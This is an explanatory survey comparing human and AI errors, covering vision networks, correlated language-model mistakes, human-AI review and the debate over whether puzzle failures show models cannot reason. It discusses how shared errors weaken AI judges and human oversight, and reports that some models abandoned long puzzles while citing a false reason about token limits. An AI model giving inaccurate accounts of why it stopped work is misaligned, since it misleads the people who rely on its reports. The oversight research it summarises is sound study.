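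A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers, on 17 kinds of altered image, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures. The best networks now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the 17 kinds, but their mistakes still differed from people's.

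OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, was the most human-like network. Its average $\kappa$ with people was 0.281, compared with 0.208 for ResNet-50. The most accurate network, Noisy Student, was trained on 300 million images and got 82.9 per cent right, but its $\kappa$ was only 0.169. Its accuracy was well above people's, which may partly explain the low $\kappa$.

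More accurate networks made mistakes more like people's on five kinds of image where people still did better, such as sketches and silhouettes. There was no such link on the other 12 kinds.

Two networks seem more likely to fail on the same images if they share training data than if they share a design. ResNet-50 failed on much the same images as VGG-16, a network with a different design trained on the same photographs, with $\kappa$ between 0.56 and 0.74 on five kinds of image. With a second ResNet-50, trained on photographs restyled as paintings, $\kappa$ ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts.

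Later networks narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports that Imagen, an image generator, made the most human-like errors yet, though two people's errors were still much more alike. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), Xu, Dickens and colleagues regrouped the same human data by how hard people had found the images. Networks trained on both pictures and text came closest to people on mildly and on severely distorted images, but none approached the agreement between two people. Most of these networks were older, so the result is weak evidence about the image abilities of current chatbots.

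Greater accuracy may even have started to make networks less like primate vision. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found on three benchmarks that this resemblance levelled off, and in some cases fell, as networks reached or passed human accuracy.

### How uncertain the measure is

Error consistency depends on a small number of shared mistakes. In the example of two reasoners who each make ten errors on 100 items, one more shared error would raise $\kappa$ from 0.33 to 0.44. Yet studies usually reported $\kappa$ without a margin of error.

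Klein and colleagues calculated those margins by resampling the images in the 2021 data thousands of times. The difference between people and machines was still clear, but many differences between networks were not. Every network's 95 per cent confidence interval overlapped with its neighbour's in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of how brain-like networks are, a version of CLIP was still first in error consistency, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

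Even with 400 images, the interval around a single $\kappa$ was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the 2021 gap between people and machines. Klein and colleagues recommend testing each person or network on at least 1,000 images that are hard enough to keep accuracy around 75 per cent.

### Different language models, same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests allow a finer comparison, because two models can both be wrong but choose different answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 language models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second set, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, two models that were both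 wrong chose the same option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The published regression for the first set implies that two models from different companies would agree on about 60 per cent of their shared failures if both had average accuracy, and about 74 per cent if both were one standard deviation above average.

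Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because wrong options are seldom equally tempting. If one option attracts 70 per cent of wrong answers and the other two attract 15 per cent each, two independent reasoners who both err will choose the same wrong answer about 54 per cent of the time. Some apparent errors are also faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. For six of those questions, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

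Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that separates these cases. Error consistency counts any two wrong answers as agreement. Their measure, CAPA, counts only matching answers, and for questions with $m$ options it sets the expected agreement at

$$p_1p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{m-1}$$

If two models each get 30 of 100 four-option questions wrong, and 20 of those questions are the same for both, their error consistency is 0.52 whichever wrong answers they give. CAPA is 0.58 if they always choose the same wrong answer on the shared questions and 0.17 if they never do. The full version of CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so a near-tie counts differently from a confident choice.

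Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the trend.

This pattern does not hold everywhere. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of everyday reasoning in 12 models, the five most similar pairs of models all came from a weaker group. Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs.

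Shared mistakes limit how accurate a vote among models can be. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a legal question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5.

In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent ($0.75^{20}$) if the firms had ranked at random. Shared error does not explain the whole gap, because accurate firms would also tend to reject the same weak applicants.

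### People and language models on the same items

The COGGYM comparison of September 2026 used 258 experiments from 100 published papers. Wu and colleagues converted each experiment into a single specification that produces both a web page for people and a prompt for models, which keeps the two versions closely matched. Each of the 50 models answered every item ten times.

The best models' fit to people's average answers ($R^2$) was much the same on images as on text, but lower on video.

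| | Best model | Two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The researchers repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new people to check whether noisy data or faulty conversion had caused the poor fit. The new averages matched the original ones with an $R^2$ of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the gap is mostly a real difference between people and the model.

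Better reasoning also doesn't seem to explain why models differ from people here. Only 11 of the 258 experiments have published accuracy figures. In those, people averaged 79 per cent and Gemini 73, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini's answers were closer to people's where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs.

$R^2$ does not measure shared failures or differences in the overall level of the answers. If people rate the blame of three drivers at 20, 40 and 60 out of 100 and a model rates them at 60, 70 and 80, $R^2$ is a perfect 1.

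Studies of individual items give mixed results. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing a single word in a question about everyday causes could lead people and models to make the same mistake, and the models' mistakes were very similar to one another. But *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a Japanese quiz question that 67 per cent of people correctly answered with "lantern", while GPT-4o answered "torch". *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of only 0.34 between human difficulty ratings and the error rates of 35 models across 2,000 mathematics questions. Kelly and colleagues compared whole categories of questions on Humanity's First Exam and found that the order of difficulty was reversed between people and models. Richardson and colleagues compared models' fallacies with a theory's predictions, not with people's answers.

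### Are human-like failures easier to predict?

If a model fails where people fail, its users might be able to guess in advance when to distrust it. Xu and colleagues claim that human-like errors make a model more predictable, but they did not test whether people can predict those errors.

The indirect evidence supports this. In the vision experiments, one person's mistakes predicted another person's better than they predicted a network's. The weak correlation in *RIDE* also suggests that someone who judged by how hard a problem looks would often misjudge where a model will fail. But people may not judge that way, since a regular user can learn that a chatbot miscounts objects in pictures even though people find counting easy. Settling the matter would take an experiment in which people predict a model's failures on particular items, including both human-like failures and others.

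### Are unlike failures easier to catch?

A reviewer who works through each item independently can catch a model's error only by getting that item right. If both are 90 per cent accurate on 100 items and $\kappa$ is 0.33, the reviewer also gets four of the model's ten errors wrong and can catch at most six. If their errors were independent, the reviewer could catch nine.

Studies of models that judge other models support this. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a Llama model 67 per cent, but on the multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51 per cent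 and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested models that list the objects in an image. When a model reviewed its own list of what was on a computer screen, it confirmed true and false entries at nearly the same rate. A second model was better at flagging errors. But on a different set of images, self-review helped two of three models.

Combining AI judgements with those of human reviewers has brought only a small benefit so far. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have gained 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. Combining their judgements gained 0.4 points. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and models' errors tended to go in the same direction.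 Prompts designed to make the models err differently reversed this in only one of 12 tests.

Reviewers can also give too much weight to an AI's agreement. If both have relied on the same misleading report, the AI's answer adds less than it seems to. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) puts the expected error of a person who ignores this overlap at

$$\frac{T + 2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

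where $\tau_A$ is the precision of the AI's evidence, $\lambda$ is the degree of overlap, and $T$ is the total precision of the background knowledge, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence. With precisions of 1, 1 and 4, the AI alone has an expected error of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. A person who uses the AI's answer does better, at 0.17, if there is no overlap. With a $\lambda$ of 0.3 the figure is 0.23, and the person would do better to leave the decision to the AI.

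The most direct evidence on human reviewers comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a study of 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight sets of safety-related tasks. People and AI made different enough errors that combining their judgements could improve accuracy considerably. But people given the forms of AI assistance tested in the study corrected the AI's errors less often, even where their overall accuracy rose.

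Help from an AI can raise a reviewer's overall accuracy while lowering it on the items the AI gets wrong. If an AI is right on 85 of 100 items, a reviewer working alone might get 56 of those 85 right, plus nine of the other 15. With the AI's help, the same reviewer might get 80 of the 85 right but only four of the 15. Overall accuracy would rise from 65 to 84 per cent, while the number of correct answers on the items the AI gets wrong would fall by more than half.

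## Human error in arguments about general intelligence

Critics cite an AI model's failures as evidence that it cannot reason at all, and defenders answer that people fail in the same ways. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study by six Apple researchers, set off a much-discussed dispute of this kind. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain point. They concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises.

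### The puzzles

Their main puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $N$ disks, a solver moves the $N-1$ smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest, then moves the smaller ones on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves is therefore

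$$M_N = 2M_{N-1} + 1 = 2^N - 1$$

Eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023. The method stays the same, but each extra disk roughly doubles the work.

In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line must swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. The fourth puzzle, Blocks World, involves restacking blocks.

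| Puzzle | Size at which accuracy collapsed | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | About 8 disks | 255 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They had no tools, and a single illegal move counted as failure. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

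Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models a method for solving each of two puzzles, but this did not help. They take this as evidence that the models cannot reliably follow logical steps. For the Tower of Hanoi, the models only had to carry out the method. But the Checker Jumping method told them to try possible moves and back out of dead ends, so they still had to do most of the searching.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

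Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the test's design. One complaint was that long solutions might exceed a model's output limit. At about ten tokens a move, a 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, while most of the models could produce up to 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the limit cannot explain the collapse at eight disks, where the solution needs only about 2,600 tokens.

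Some models stopped working through the Tower of Hanoi puzzle long before they reached their token limit. The blog post *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* reports that, with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, then printed a wrong list of moves without working through them.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models failed by giving up, defined as abandoning the puzzle on the grounds that it was too long. Giving up accounted for 73 per cent of failures by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66 per cent by DeepSeek-R1, both of which Apple had tested, but only 11 per cent by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5 per cent by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Further training on solutions that did not involve giving up cut the behaviour by more than half.

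Lawsen's second complaint was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds only three people. The study had scored models as failing these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues now exclude them and note that accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, a solvable case.

Lawsen also asked models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran few trials. The program is also a common exercise for beginners, so the models may have memorised it. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student asking to use software in an exam that tests integration by hand. As with GPT-4's use of code on letter analogies, the right test conditions depend on the ability being measured. Writing a program is evidence that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry out the steps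 itself.

### Small slips in a long list

A sudden collapse need not mean that a model has stopped reasoning. If each move is correct with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the chance of completing $L$ moves without one is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^L$$

In a test by Igbinedion and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 82 per cent of seven-disk puzzles. An error rate of about one in 640 moves would produce that score, and the same rate roughly matches the model's results on larger puzzles.

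| Disks | Moves | Solved | Expected with one slip in 640 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 82% | 82% |
| 8 | 255 | 55% | 67% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 16% | 20% |

With about 30 puzzles of each size, the differences could be due to chance. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using disks with shuffled labels, so that models could not reproduce a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed there too, in the pattern expected if small random errors accumulate.

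*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a system with genuine reasoning would get worse gradually as puzzles get harder, while one that relies on shallow patterns would collapse. Human error undermines this assumption, because a careful clerk who got 499 moves in 500 right would complete a five-disk puzzle 94 per cent of the time but a ten-disk puzzle only 13 per cent of the time.

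Occasional slips do not explain all of the models' errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing it went wrong as early as the fourth of 11 moves. A low, steady slip rate cannot produce both results, so the model probably planned badly in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that its training data contained few examples of that puzzle.

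Neither Shojaee and colleagues nor the critics discussed here tested whether people would do better. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* relies on its author's guess that he or she could not write out 1,023 moves without an error. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, supports the Apple study but concedes that many people go wrong with eight disks, though he gives no figures. It is plausible that people would fail too, but without a human baseline nobody can say at what puzzle size or how often.

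Newer models have also had trouble. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and found sharp collapses in performance. Neither their study nor Igbinedion and colleagues' covers the best models of late 2026, so they do not show where the limits are now.

A multi-agent system can complete much longer tasks than a single model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one that completed more than a million moves without a mistake. Checking each step greatly reduces errors. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would make about 1,000 errors over the 1,048,575 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. If the system instead took a majority vote among five independent attempts at every move, it would have a 99 per cent chance of making none.

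### The parity argument

The reply that people would fail too is an example of the *parity argument*, which holds that a failing people share cannot show that an AI system lacks reasoning or intelligence. In full, it runs:

1. A model makes errors of a certain kind, such as going wrong in a list of 1,023 moves.
2. The critic assumes that anything that makes errors of this kind cannot reason.
3. People make errors of this kind.
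4. People can reason.
5. The critic's assumption is therefore false.
6. So the model's errors do not prove that it cannot reason.

Research on human reliability supports the third premise, finding high error rates in basic tasks even when people check their work. By one estimate, the error rate for multiplying five-digit numbers is about 1.5 per cent. Critics once treated poor arithmetic as a sign that language models did not understand numbers, but by early 2025 OpenAI's o3-mini could multiply nine-digit numbers exactly.

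Scott Alexander's satirical dialogue *What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?* imagines a critic who rejects the fourth premise. Iblis, the devil in Islamic tradition, tells God that humans only match patterns and do not truly understand mathematics. He cites people who fail the Linda problem and someone who cannot see that two things weigh the same if each weighs a pound. God replies with the excuses that people make for language models: the human had no scratchpad, the question was ambiguous, and that version is obsolete. The dialogue provides no data, but it makes the fair point that anyone who accepts the critic's assumption has to apply it to people as well.

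Sarah Constantin's essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* qualifies the fourth premise. Constantin wrote it in 2019 about GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2's stories looked normal at a glance but contained absurdities, such as four-horned unicorns named after their single horn. Some of Constantin's acquaintances could not find such mistakes even when asked to look for them.

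Constantin concluded that people on autopilot may be doing something much like GPT-2, not that GPT-2 could reason. People can also concentrate and follow an argument step by step, which Constantin thought machine learning generally couldn't do at the time. The essay is based on personal observation, and reasoning models have since made its view of machines outdated. But it identifies a weakness in the parity argument. If a model at its best makes the same errors as a person who is barely paying attention, the two are not equal in ability.

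### How far the argument reaches

The parity argument is valid. People can reason and still make errors, so some errors do not prove that a system cannot reason. But the argument does not show that the system can reason. A program that moves disks at random will also fail at the Tower of Hanoi, and nobody would conclude that it can reason just because people fail too.

Nor does the argument rule out treating errors as evidence. A more careful critic could drop the second premise and say only that an error makes reasoning less likely. How much less depends on how often reasoners make the same error:

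$$\frac{P(\text{no reasoning} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{reasoning} \mid \text{error})} = \frac{P(\text{no reasoning})}{P(\text{reasoning})} \times \frac{P(\text{error} \mid \text{no reasoning})}{P(\text{error} \mid \text{reasoning})}$$

Suppose a system is equally likely to be able to reason or not, and that a system without reasoning always fails the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. If reasoners also fail 90 per cent of the time, a failure raises the probability that the system can't reason only from 50 to 53 per cent. On an easier puzzle that reasoners fail 10 per cent of the time and other systems fail 90 per cent of the time, a failure raises it to 90 per cent. Human failure rates therefore matter, but nobody in the dispute measured them. If people easily solve River Crossing with three pairs, the models' failures on it are much stronger evidence that they can't reason than their failures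 on the Tower of Hanoi.

People and models can also make similar errors at very different rates. A model that got 30 per cent of five-digit multiplications wrong would make the same kind of error as people, but 20 times as often.

A system that makes errors only as often as people do may still be unsuitable for a particular job. Marcus argues that people invented calculators because they make mistakes, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of computers. He would not trust infrastructure to a system that forgets to carry the one, even though people sometimes forget too. This is a strong argument about what to build and where to use it, but a weaker one about whether a system is intelligent, since no human would meet Marcus's standard.

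### Noticing errors, getting help and learning

A better argument for the sceptics is that people can notice a mistake, ask for help and do better next time. If models cannot, they would differ from people in an important way even if their error rates were equal.

In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that a language model cannot tell when it is wrong, because it has no representation of truth and cannot form or revise beliefs. He and his colleagues asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources and explain their ratings. The ratings were often similar, but people's explanations referred to facts and past events, while the models' relied on patterns in language. This is evidence that people and models justify their answers differently, but it cannot establish that models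 have no representation of truth, since the comparison did not examine their internal workings.

Models sometimes correct themselves. Shojaee and colleagues found that on medium-sized puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually tried wrong solutions before reaching the right one, but on large puzzles it often stuck with an early mistake. *LEAD* (2026) also treats failure to recover from an error as the main obstacle in long runs of these puzzles. People sometimes miss errors too, like the students who preferred the invalid argument about Linda.

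A model with access to a programming tool can write and run a script to solve the Tower of Hanoi, as a sensible person would. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* counts a model's refusal to write out thousands of moves as good judgement. However, Igbinedion and colleagues found that the models that gave up had enough room to finish and had overestimated their token use by about 24 per cent, so the reason they gave for stopping was false. Refusing may still have been sensible, because at an error rate of one in 640 moves, the chance of completing 12 disks is less than 1 in 500.

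Help can also mislead people. Groups of three did much better than individuals on the Linda problem, but Asch's participants did worse in a group, and reviewers assisted by an AI corrected fewer of its errors.

The sceptics' strongest argument is about learning. A person who practises the Tower of Hanoi can remember the method a week later, and Marcus says a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn it. A model can improve within a conversation, as GPT-3 did after seeing two solved puzzles, but it normally keeps nothing from that conversation unless its developers retrain it or give it stored notes. However, practice doesn't always bring people closer to a norm, as the experiment with repeated gambles showed.

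### A well-educated adult as the standard

Some definitions of general intelligence explicitly compare AI with people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both its range of mental abilities and its skill in each. It divides cognition into ten abilities, drawing on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on ability tests. Each ability makes up 10 per cent of the total score, and a system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI.

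| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

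The score of zero for storing memories supports the sceptics' point about learning, at least for models up to 2025. The working-memory scores weaken another of Marcus's arguments. He says that people fail at long tasks because they lack memory, but that a model with gigabytes of memory should not fail for that reason. Storing a lot of information is different from keeping track of a changing list, and GPT-5 earned less than half the marks for working memory. Marcus co-authored the definition, although its human standard is lower than the one he set in his reply to the Apple study.

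Because the total is a simple sum, a system could score 90 per cent without being able to store any new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a severe weakness in one ability usually impairs a person as a whole, and varies how much strong abilities can make up for weak ones. A standard way to do this is a power mean:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

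where $s_i$ is the share of the marks earned for ability $i$. With $p = 1$, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57 per cent. With $p = 0.5$, its score falls to 49 per cent. As $p$ approaches zero, so does the score, because one of the ten abilities is at zero.

A strict rule of this kind has problems when applied to people. A well-educated adult who is deaf would score badly on hearing, and one with amnesia would score badly on storing memories, but both can still reason about a wide range of subjects. A low score in one ability can therefore show that a system falls short of a typical adult's range of abilities, but not that it lacks general intelligence in every sense of the term.

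### Which adult, on which day?

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for stating precisely whom it compares machines with. But "well-educated adult" is still imprecise. Hendrycks and colleagues say they test abilities that well-educated people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all such people. Suppose 90 per cent of adults would pass each of the ten parts. If passing one part were independent of passing the others, only 35 per cent of adults would pass all ten ($0.9^{10}$). People's abilities tend to be correlated, so the real figure would be higher, but scoring 100 per cent could still require more ability than the typical graduate has. Testing a representative sample of adults on the whole set, as Burnell and colleagues propose for their own standard, would show how many people pass all ten parts.

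A tired adult might fail parts of the tests that the same adult would pass when rested, so scores can vary by day as well as by person. If the definition concerns competence, people and models should both take the tests under conditions that bring out their best. GPT-5's scores come from its "Auto" mode, which automatically adjusts how much reasoning to use, so they may be closer to its typical performance than to its best.

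A standard of general intelligence based on human proficiency does not have to include human biases. A system that exceeds human proficiency also meets the standard, so never committing the conjunction fallacy does not disqualify a model. People's errors affect only the score needed to pass, and a system can reach that score regardless of which questions it gets wrong.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises a more basic assumption, that all minds can be ranked on one scale with humans as the benchmark. Mathematics illustrates the difficulty. AI models had solved some open problems by 2026, but this would add nothing to their mathematics score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. The score covers arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, and GPT-5 had already earned full marks in 2025. A system could produce research that almost no well-educated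 adult could follow and still fall short of AGI because of its memory or vision.

Unlike the parity argument, AI-produced proofs provide positive evidence of reasoning. A correct proof of an open problem is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, and the model cannot have copied the proof from its training data if nobody had found it. Such proofs do not refute the Apple study's findings about older models that worked through puzzles without tools, but they make failure at a long, repetitive task a poor reason to deny that language models can reason.
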